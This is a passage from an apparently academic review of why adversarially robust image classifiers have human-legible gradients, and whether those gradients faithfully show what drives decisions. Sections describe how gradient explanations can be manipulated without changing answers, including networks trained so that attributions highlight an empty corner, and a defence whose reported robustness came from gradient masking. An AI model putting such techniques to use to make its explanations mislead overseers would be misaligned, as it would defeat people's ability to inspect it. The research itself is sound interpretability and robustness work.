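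The gradient of a linear classifier gives its decision rule exactly, so the gradient is as faithful after robust training as before. Robust training made the explanation easier to read by making the rule simpler to describe. The robust classifier gives less weight to the best evidence, so accuracy on unaltered points fell from about 98.7% to 90.8%.

### Likeness to the input

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that people often recognise the input image in a robust network's gradient. They define alignment, α, as the absolute value of the inner product of the image and the gradient, divided by the length of the gradient. Alignment is large when the image and the gradient have the same pattern of high and low values.

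For a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of the score ⟨x, z⟩, the gradient is the weight vector z. The quickest way to change the answer is to move straight along z or against it, and each unit of distance changes the score by ‖z‖. The distance ρ to the decision boundary is therefore the size of the score divided by ‖z‖, which is also the alignment:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\alpha(x)$$

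With weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), the score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The weight vector, which is also the gradient, has length 5, so the input's distance from the decision boundary and its alignment with the gradient are both 10/5 = 2. Moving the input 2 units, to (0.8, −0.6), brings the score to zero. With weights (1, −1), the original input has a score of 1, and both quantities fall to about 0.71. For a linear classifier of this kind, the two quantities are always equal, so an input is harder to attack the more it aligns with the gradient.

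A constant term is enough to break the equality. If the score is 3a + 4b − 5, the input (2, 1) scores 5 and lies only 1 unit from the boundary, but its alignment is still 2. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are linear in small regions, with a different gradient and constant in each. For these networks Etmann and colleagues derive the bound

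$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\alpha^{\dagger}(x)+\frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|}$$

Here ρ̃ is the distance to the boundary estimated from the gradients at x. The vector g† is the gradient of the gap between the winning class's score and its nearest rival's, α† is the alignment computed with g†, and β† is the constant part of the gap. If the constant part is large, an image can be far from the boundary without resembling the gradient. Most pictures of gradients use the gradient of the winning score alone, which adds another error term.

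Etmann and colleagues tested the link between robustness and alignment by training networks of varying robustness, penalising the size of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial examples. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, the images furthest from the decision boundary also had the highest alignment. Within the ImageNet networks, they saw no correlation between an image's distance from the boundary and its alignment. They suggest that the penalty makes ImageNet networks more nearly linear, which would strengthen the link on average but leave it weak for individual images.

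The ImageNet result is also odd because the median inner product of image and gradient was about zero, so the product was negative roughly as often as it was positive. Alignment ignores the sign, so a gradient resembling the photographic negative of an image counts as much as one resembling the image. An increase in alignment on ImageNet means that the inner products spread further from zero in both directions.

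Even a perfect link between robustness and alignment would be weak evidence that gradients are faithful. The gradients (3, 4) and (1, −1) describe their respective linear classifiers equally well, yet the first resembles the input (2, 1) far more than the second. A copy of the input image would have the highest possible alignment, whatever the classifier. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On a digit, for example, marking an empty area as important does not increase a gradient's alignment, although the absence of a stroke can distinguish one digit from another.

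### Gradients near the data manifold

The data manifold is the small region of input space that contains natural inputs. Most changes to a photograph of an animal, such as adding static, move it off the manifold, while a few, such as turning the animal's head, keep it on. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) proposes that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to directions near this manifold, so that following the gradient produces something like a natural image.

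They estimated an image's distance from the manifold by how poorly an autoencoder reconstructed it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and one trained on natural images reconstructs unnatural ones poorly. On MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made against robust networks were closer to the manifold than those made against standard networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still. An autoencoder probably also reconstructs smooth changes better than noisy ones, so smoothness may explain part of this difference.

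Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so the shortest path across it leads off the data manifold. In their account, adversarial training removes the tilt, and the shortest path then leads towards real examples of the other class. They confirmed this in a two-dimensional problem with two Gaussian clouds, which Ilyas and colleagues describe as a special case of their own theorem.

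Kim and colleagues also saw that a sharp picture need not be accurate, citing earlier work on two popular methods whose clear images turned out to be partial reconstructions of the input, unrelated to the network's decision. They therefore ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the gradient, replaced between 10% and 90% of them with a constant, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the lowest-ranked pixels should lower it less. By this standard, the gradients generally improved as the training budget grew and worsened as accuracy on unaltered images rose. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained with an l2 budget, in the test that removed the lowest-ranked pixels. Because the test trains a new network on the altered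 images, it shows whether the marked pixels carry information about the class, but not whether the original network used that information.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turned the manifold idea into a theory. At an image x on the manifold, let Pₓ be the projection onto the directions that stay on it. Let u be random noise and u_off the part of the noise that leads off the manifold. For one output f of a network, they define two ratios:

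$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\qquad\qquad \frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The ratio on the left is small if off-manifold noise causes little of the change in the output, a property they call off-manifold robustness. The ratio on the right is small if little of the gradient points off the manifold. Their main theorem is that the two ratios are equal in the limit of small Gaussian noise. This is because small noise changes the output by the inner product of the noise and the gradient, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's component in the directions the noise covers. For example, if the manifold is a horizontal line, both ratios are 1/10 for a gradient of (3, 1) and 9/10 for a gradient of (1, 3).

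The theorem holds for any differentiable function, so it doesn't explain why training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues offer an argument for this, but not a proof. A penalty on the gradient discourages sensitivity equally in all directions. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold, because the classes differ there, so the ordinary training loss counteracts the penalty in those directions but not in off-manifold ones.

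They also ask what the gradient of an ideal classifier would look like. A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true distribution of images in each class and computes the exact probability of the class given the image. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

$$\nabla_x \log p(i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$$

Every term on the right points along the manifold, so the gradient does too. We can divide the image into a signal, which depends on the class, and a distractor, which does not. The distractor contributes the same vector d to the gradient for every class. Since the probabilities sum to one, its total contribution is d − d = 0. The gradient of the ideal classifier therefore lies on what the paper calls the signal manifold, and highlights only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. The hypothesis is that gradients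 look right to people exactly when they have this property.

"Signal" here is a statistical term for anything in the image that carries information about the class. If birds in the data usually sit on branches, the branches are part of the signal. Under the theory, a perfectly aligned gradient can therefore highlight a spurious feature, and the theory alone gives no way to tell it from a core feature.

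The experiments showed three regimes. With weak robustness, CIFAR-10 networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As robustness increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed, and the networks entered the regime the paper calls Bayes-aligned. With excessive robustness, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The peak in similarity at moderate robustness, mentioned earlier, falls in the Bayes-aligned regime. Another test placed a letter A above or below each handwritten digit as a distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

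One weakness of the similarity measurements as evidence of faithfulness is that they used the gradients of the class scores before the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the main comparison summed these gradients over all ten classes. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score changes all the gradients but none of the probabilities. A raw score's gradient can therefore contain a picture that plays no part in the decision, and the sum over all classes is especially vulnerable to this. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) suggests that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attack during training depends on their gradients. That is plausible for the gradient of the loss, which PGD uses, but adding the same function to every score leaves the loss unchanged on attacked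 images too.

The theory also covers only real images and those close to them. Salvatore and colleagues found that even robust networks can give confident answers to noise-like images, and a well-aligned gradient at a photograph doesn't rule this out.

Researchers still use the manifold account. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) offers it as a possible reason why attackers can reconstruct faces more easily from more robust models, whose gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it to justify building explanations on adversarially trained networks.

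### Gradients and the decision boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) connect legibility to faithfulness more directly than the other accounts do. "Normal" in the title refers to the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary. They argue that for a linear classifier, only this vector faithfully explains which side of the boundary an input is on, and the gradient provides it. In a deep network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to an extension of one of these pieces past where the piece ends, and so describe a boundary that does not exist there.

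The gap shrinks if the gradient changes slowly. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the normal there. If the gradient g changes by at most λ per unit of distance between x and x′, then

$$\|n-g(x)\|\;\le\;\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

Adversarial training moves the boundary further away, which by itself loosens this bound, so the argument requires the gradient to become steadier by a larger factor than the distance grows. To see whether the gap shrinks in practice, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at 1,500 ImageNet photographs with the gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for one trained with an l2 budget of 3. It was 2.25 for a network trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and 1.61 for one trained with 8/255. This distance also depends on the lengths of the gradients,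 which robust training tends to reduce, so part of the drop may come from shorter gradients rather than closer agreement in direction.

Adversarial training must also have changed the boundary itself, in a way that puts more weight on the object. Wang and colleagues measured the share of each attribution that fell inside a box drawn around the object. The share was 0.47 for the standard network and 0.60 for the robust one, whether they used the ordinary gradient or the gradient at the boundary. If the robust network's gradients were more legible only because they matched its boundary better, the gradient at the standard network's boundary should have looked good too.

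They did get better results from the standard network with boundary-based integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the line from the nearest boundary point to the image. With this method, the share was 0.54 for the standard network and 0.74 for the robust one. But smoothing the ordinary gradient over noisy copies of the image, which doesn't use the boundary, scored 0.55 on the standard network. A box around the object also shows where people expect the evidence to be, and the classifier may use evidence elsewhere.

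### Changed decisions or image statistics

The accounts agree in the problem with two Gaussian clouds. Robust training reduces the weight on a non-robust feature, which rotates the decision boundary and turns the gradient towards the direction in which the data vary most. The distance from the centre of a class to the boundary rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the alignment of the input with the gradient rises equally, because the two quantities are identical for a linear classifier. Such a classifier has the same gradient at every input, so the gradient can't become more legible unless the decision rule changes.

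In a deep network these things can occur separately. The account of Ilyas and colleagues still requires a changed decision function, and it predicts that legibility comes with lower accuracy, because the network stops using some predictive patterns. Kim and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and gradient quality, which fits this prediction. On the boundary account, legibility is a by-product of a smoother decision function. This account predicts that as gradients become easier to read, they also indicate the nearby boundary more accurately. The unchanged score of 0.47 at the standard network's own boundary suggests that smoothness alone does not produce legibility, and that the network also has to use different features.

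Likeness to the input and closeness to the manifold are weaker conditions, because they compare a gradient with images and do not depend on how the network uses the features the gradient shows. If the gradient is of a probability or a loss, closeness to the manifold does restrict the decision function, since the output then changes little off the manifold. But the gradient of a raw score could look the same because of a term shared by all the class scores, which would reflect only the statistics of images.

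The accounts also disagree about where the invisible patterns are. Kim and colleagues place them off the manifold, in directions that a network has no good reason to use, while the relabelling experiment suggests that real photographs contain them and that they help to classify new ones. Both could be nearly right, because a direction in which photographs vary only slightly can still carry information about the class, as the second coordinate does in the Gaussian example. An autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers would probably discard that direction as off-manifold noise. In that case, a gradient confined to the estimated manifold would omit real evidence. The omission is accurate for a robust network that has stopped using this evidence, but a network trained only to have human-looking gradients might still use it.

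## Human-like gradients without adversarial robustness

Anyone who can edit a network's code can make some of its gradients look like any picture they choose without changing any of its answers. So at least one kind of legible gradient doesn't require robustness. Researchers have also trained networks directly to have legible gradients, and designed one that had them without adversarial training, then tested how well these networks withstood adversarial attacks. Because these experiments also changed the networks' answers, they are better evidence on whether adversarially trained networks only look legible.

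### Adding the same function to every score

The argument that a raw score's gradient can show things that play no part in the decision comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. It follows from the formula for the softmax, where f_i is the raw score, or logit, of class i:

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

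Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, which cancels. The network's probabilities for each image, attacked or not, therefore don't change, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, a and b, and a network's scores are 3a for "cat" and a for "dog". If a = 1, the scores are 3 and 1, the probability of "cat" is about 0.88, and the gradient of the cat score is (3, 0). Adding 10b to both scores leaves their difference at 2a, so the probability of "cat" is still about 0.88 whatever the value of b, but the gradient of the cat score becomes (3, 10). Judging by this gradient, b looks more than three times as important as a, even though it has no influence on the answer.

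If the input x is a photograph, g could be c‖x‖²/2, whose gradient is c times the photograph. With a large c, the gradient of every class score would look like the photograph, but the network would be exactly as easy to attack as before.

The gradient of the log-probability survives this change, because it subtracts the average gradient of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla_x\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla_x f_i(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x)$$

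In the example, the original scores give a log-probability gradient of (3, 0) − 0.88·(3, 0) − 0.12·(1, 0) = (0.24, 0). The altered scores give the same result: (3, 10) − 0.88·(3, 10) − 0.12·(1, 10) = (0.24, 0). The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so its gradient is also unchanged. The alteration therefore doesn't affect the gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues, who plotted the gradient of the loss, but it can affect the images of Kaur and colleagues, who followed the gradient of the raw score.

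Loss gradients are not fully reliable either. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to a pixel value can change by as much as 10. They also note that the loss gradient is close to zero when a network is very confident, so small irregularities left over from training can dominate the gradient.

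But the wave is a weaker trick than the shared function. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the wave completes a cycle about every 0.0006, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. Averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image would therefore remove nearly all of the wave's contribution, whereas no amount of averaging removes a shared function.

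### The implicit density model

If the gradient of a raw score can look like anything, it's odd that in practice it often shows something of the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier contains an unintended model of what images look like. They treat each score as the logarithm of a density, up to a constant Z:

$$p(x,\,y=i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret read the exponential of a class score as an unnormalised joint density of the image and that class, which they call the implicit density model. This reading is consistent with any softmax classifier, because dividing the exponential by its sum over all classes gives back the softmax. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of a class score then points towards images that are more typical of the class. Nothing in ordinary training requires these densities to be right, because the loss depends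 only on the class probabilities.

The reading also splits every raw score into two parts:

$$f_i(x)=\log p(i\mid x)+\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The first part determines the decision, while the second is the same for every class and measures how typical the image is overall. In the altered example, the cat score's gradient of (3, 10) is the sum of (0.24, 0) from the first part and (2.76, 10) from the second, so a person looking at it would see almost entirely the second part.

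To test the idea, they trained four versions of a ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained the first in the ordinary way. For the second, they added a term called score matching, which pushes the gradients of the network's scores towards those of the true density. For the third, they added a term that pushes the gradients away from them, and for the fourth, a penalty on the gradient's length. They generated images from each network by following the gradients of its scores, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

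The separate classifier succeeded 59% of the time for the ordinary network, 73% with score matching and 16% with the opposite term. The gradients also looked clearer with score matching and noisier with the opposite term. So the look of a gradient depends at least partly on how well the network models images. The test doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the networks' accuracy varied between 72% and 78%, so their decisions changed too. The classifier succeeded most often, 80% of the time, with the penalty on the gradient's length, although that penalty contains no information about the density. This kind of penalty is also known to make networks harder to attack. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that score matching may have effects like those of adversarial training, but they did not test this.

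Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to pick the least important pixels in an image, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen with the score-matched network's gradients than with its own. The score-matched gradients probably did better because they locate the object, not because they describe the ordinary network's computation, which is a reason to be cautious about clear pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using raw-score gradients to interpret classifiers.

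### Training for legible gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual question. They trained networks on unaltered images only, with a penalty on the direction of the gradient:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

Here g(x, t) is a target picture that shows how to change image x to look more like class t. The simplest targets point from x towards a representative of the class, such as the average of the class's training images. The best targets come from a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make a noisy image more typical of a class. Subtracting its estimate without the class label from its estimate with the label leaves the part specific to the class.

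A function shared by all the scores can't satisfy this penalty, because each class has a different target. If the target is always the direction from x to the average image of class t, a network that matched it perfectly at every image would have to score each class only by the distance between x and that class's average image. The penalty therefore influences the decision rule itself.

It also made the networks more robust. Under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the diffusion targets had a robust accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 60.8% for one adversarially trained with that budget and 0% for the standard network. Training with the class averages, which are little more than coloured blurs, gave 47.3%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs, the diffusion targets gave 66% and adversarial training 46%. A heavier penalty increased robustness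 and produced gradients that the authors judged clearer. The training lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 78.6%.

One of their own results, for a different type of network called a vision transformer, doesn't fit the pattern. Its gradients were clearer after training with the class averages than after ordinary training, but its robust accuracy was 13.7% with the l2 budget and only 0.2% with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

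The penalty constrains only the gradient's direction, but training may also shorten the gradient, and a network with shorter gradients is harder to attack regardless of what those gradients look like. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) included a control for this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a new network to have short gradients that point the same way as attribution maps from an adversarially trained network. In the control, they shuffled the pixels of each map, which keeps the values but destroys the picture.

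Under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.7% for the standard network, 29.2% for the network trained on shuffled maps, and 46.6% for the network trained on intact maps. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require a meaningful picture. The picture mattered much more at 8/255, where robust accuracy was 1.9% with shuffled maps and 14.3% with intact ones. At that budget, maps from a standard network did no better than shuffled ones.

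The intact maps came from a robust network, so training on them may have transferred its robustness as well as its legibility. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the maps usually improved the results further, which copying alone would not explain. But the smoothed maps came from the same robust network, so this only partly answers the worry. The study's penalties also apply only to the raw score of the correct class, so a network could in principle satisfy them by adding the same function of the input to every class's score, which would leave its answers unchanged. The gain in robustness shows that training did more than this.

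Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained networks for stable explanations instead of legible ones. The explanations were class activation maps, coarse heat maps that divide a class's score among regions of the image, so that the values in a map add up to the score (up to a constant factor). Suppose a photograph scores 5 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish". To make "fish" win, an attack has to close the gap of 3, so the values in the two maps must change by a total of at least 3. If training keeps the total change below 3, the attack fails, whether or not people can make sense of the maps.

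The maps for the correct class and the rival classes both have to stay stable. When Boopathy and colleagues stabilised only the map for the correct class, robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was 6.5%, compared with 27% when they also included the rival classes. Their training searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, so it closely resembles adversarial training with a different quantity to maximise. The networks also developed features that the researchers judged human-like, as adversarially trained networks do.

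The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the three methods at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The attacks differ in strength, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study | Aim of the extra training term | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with adversarial training | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | Gradients like a diffusion model's | 78.6% | 24.0% | 37.6% | AutoAttack |
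| Noack and colleagues | Gradients like a robust network's | 85.7% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 40-step PGD |
| Boopathy and colleagues | Stable activation maps | 73.5% | 27.0% | 17.0% | 200-step PGD |

The apparent advantage of Boopathy and colleagues' method over adversarial training comes from a comparison on 200 test images with a weak baseline. Their adversarially trained network was 17% accurate under attack, while the 2018 adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard is 44% accurate under a generally stronger attack.

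### Small perturbation budgets

Adversarial training itself can produce legible gradients with little robustness if the perturbation budget is small. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with l-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In the published pictures, the gradients of all four networks follow the object, while those of the standard network look like noise. Attacks with a budget of 32/255 often turned a cat into a recognisable dog, or a frog into a deer, even for networks trained with the smaller budgets.

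The network trained at 1/255 would fail any robustness test at the usual budget of 8/255. Under a 10-step PGD attack with that budget, its robust accuracy was 4.5%, compared with 47.4% for the network trained at 8/255. A stronger attack would lower both figures. The network trained at 1/255 is still less fragile than a standard one, since it kept 34% accuracy under an attack of 4/255 that reduced the standard network's accuracy to almost zero.

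Its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.95%, almost the same as the standard network's 90.88%. This fits poorly with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which gradients become legible because the network gives up predictive patterns. Perhaps the network gave up only the most fragile patterns, which contributed little to accuracy but made the gradient look like noise.

More robustness can even make explanations less human-like. Aggarwal and colleagues drew a box around the region of each bird photograph that a network's activation map highlighted, and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with a box that people had drawn around the bird. The boxes overlapped sufficiently 60% of the time for the standard network, and 78%, 75% and 70% of the time for networks trained with increasingly large perturbation budgets.

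### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people, which they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. To support it, they built a classifier that receives several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Separate classifiers then make predictions from different layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling them and taking a middling or near-top score for each class instead of the average, so that an attacker can't succeed by badly fooling a single layer.

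Without adversarial training, the system scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. In 2024, those scores would have put it level with the top three CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and ahead of every CIFAR-100 model. Adversarial perturbations against it looked like features of the target class.

The robustness did not hold up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system with the published code and confirmed that its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Their own attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The difference was due to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist near an image but the gradient does not lead towards the nearest ones. Their plot of the loss around an image was covered in spikes.

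Zhang and colleagues got past the spikes in stages. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 54%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real system, which lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random runs lowered it to 28%, and more steps and a different loss lowered it further. All these results come from 100 test images. Fort found that a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation had let perturbations grow far beyond the budget, and the figures here are the corrected ones. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the original paper's larger and adversarially trained models because those were not public.

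Zhang and colleagues still describe the system's gradients as "highly perceptually aligned". They mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but was only moderately robust. The newer system's gradients are probably legible because of its input. Part of the gradient reaches the image through the 4 × 4 copy, in which each value covers a block of 64 pixels, so broad shapes appear more strongly than fine noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found that building a perturbation from several resolutions makes it look meaningful even when the target is an ordinary pretrained classifier.

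### Uninformative gradients at the same accuracy

Conversely, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, trained networks with an extra loss term that pushed their input gradients towards a meaningless patch in the top left corner of every image. The networks classified as accurately as ones trained without it.

One of their datasets places a large handwritten digit somewhere on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise. Only the large digit determines the label, so they measured how much the highest-rated pixels overlapped with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the plain input gradient, the overlap fell from 0.117 to 0.002. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, it fell only from 0.252 to 0.158, although the maps had become unreadable to people.

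Bhalla and colleagues' own method fine-tunes a copy of the network until it is robust to the removal of irrelevant pixels, then finds the smallest set of pixels that preserves the answer. The method's overlap was 0.461 for the normal network and 0.454 for the manipulated one. The manipulated network evidently still used the digit, even though its gradient highlighted an empty corner.

The normal network's overlap was already poor, at 0.117, so the manipulation could not lower it much. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the two networks compute their answers in the same way. But an overseer who compared their gradients would conclude that they used completely different evidence, and would probably be wrong.

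### Whether the legibility of robust models is cosmetic

A legible gradient is some evidence of robustness if nobody set out to produce it. It stops being evidence once a designer has trained the network to produce it or added a component that smooths gradients. Zhang and colleagues call arguments from interpretability "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". An attack tailored to the network measures robustness directly, so there is little reason to infer it from a picture of the gradient.

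If the rival view is right, human-looking gradients need not change a network's decisions much. This is exactly true for gradients of the raw scores. For gradients of the loss, the closest example is the transformer that Ganz and colleagues trained with class averages. It lost only 1.5 points of accuracy and gained almost no l-infinity robustness, but its l2 robustness rose from 0.9% to 13.7%, so its decisions did change.

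There is also a limit to how far the loss gradient and the decision rule can separate. The difference in loss ℓ between two images x and x′ is the sum of the gradient's contributions along the line between them:

$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla \ell\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\cdot(x'-x)\,dt$$

As the example of the rapid wave suggests, a network can have a legible gradient at isolated photographs while using almost any decision rule. But if following the gradient keeps adding bird features until an image of a dog becomes one of a bird, those features must be changing the loss along the whole path.

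By this standard, the legibility of adversarially trained networks is not cosmetic. Tsipras and colleagues followed loss gradients to forty times the perturbation size used in training and still found recognisable features, which neither a shared function nor a rapid wave could produce. But the standard is easy to meet. Even the CIFAR-10 network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained against perturbations of 1/255 appears to meet it, so visible features do influence that network's answers. Yet an attack of 8/255, which people would hardly notice, makes nearly all of its correct answers wrong. A person looking at the network's clear gradients would have no reason to expect this.

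## Whether the attributions of robust models show what decides the output

Visible features evidently influence a robust network's answers in general, but an overseer usually wants to know which parts of a particular image produced a particular answer. The optimistic argument depends on the attributions of robust models identifying those parts correctly. This is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on. Researchers therefore either remove the pixels that an attribution ranks highly and measure how much worse the network performs, or build images in which they know where the evidence is.

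### Removing pixels and retraining

A photograph with many pixels blanked out is unlike anything a network saw in training, so the network's accuracy may fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

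Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy soon dropped without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't drop until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

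For standard networks, removing the pixels with the largest gradients did no more damage than removing random ones, both on ImageNet and on two other sets of photographs. The same was true of integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line from a blank image to the real one and multiply the result by the difference between the two images. Kim and colleagues used a version of this test and got more favourable results for robust networks, but they tested only on CIFAR-10.

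### The DiffROAR measure

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison more direct. They rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient and make two new datasets. One keeps only the top k% of pixels and sets the rest to zero, while the other keeps only the bottom k%. They then train a new network on each dataset and subtract:

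$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

If the new networks reached 60% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 45% with the bottom tenth, the score would be 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful for classifying the images than those with the smallest.

Standard ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the new networks were given fewer than about 40% of the pixels. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the perturbation budget, for both l2 and l-infinity budgets. When the new networks were given 20% of the pixels, standard networks of three other designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while networks of those designs trained with an l-infinity budget of 6/255 scored about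 15.

Shah and colleagues also tested simple fully connected networks, and the standard ones did not always do badly. On photographs of house numbers, they scored above zero at every k below 100%, although robust ones scored 10 to 30 points higher when the new networks saw a tenth of the pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the standard ones did no better than a random ranking. A standard ResNet-18 did better on CIFAR-10 when the ranking took into account the signs of the gradient and the pixel value instead of only the gradient's size, but it still did worse than robust ones.

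The main pattern held when the group changed the retraining settings, filled the removed pixels with noise, or took the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. The last check rules out distortion by a function shared by all the class scores.

### Images with a known location for the evidence

Like Kim and colleagues' test, DiffROAR can't prove what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern for both classes, a square with two diagonals. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

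Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the patch changed almost none of their answers, so both evidently classify by the digit. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the patch and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Experiments with other pairs of digits and with all ten gave the same result.

They explain this as feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of standard networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit. These networks had learned to use only the top position, since their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

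Five attribution methods besides plain gradients, including integrated gradients, also highlighted both blocks for standard networks. For robust networks, they highlighted only the digit, except for layer-wise relevance propagation, which still highlighted both blocks on a ResNet-18.

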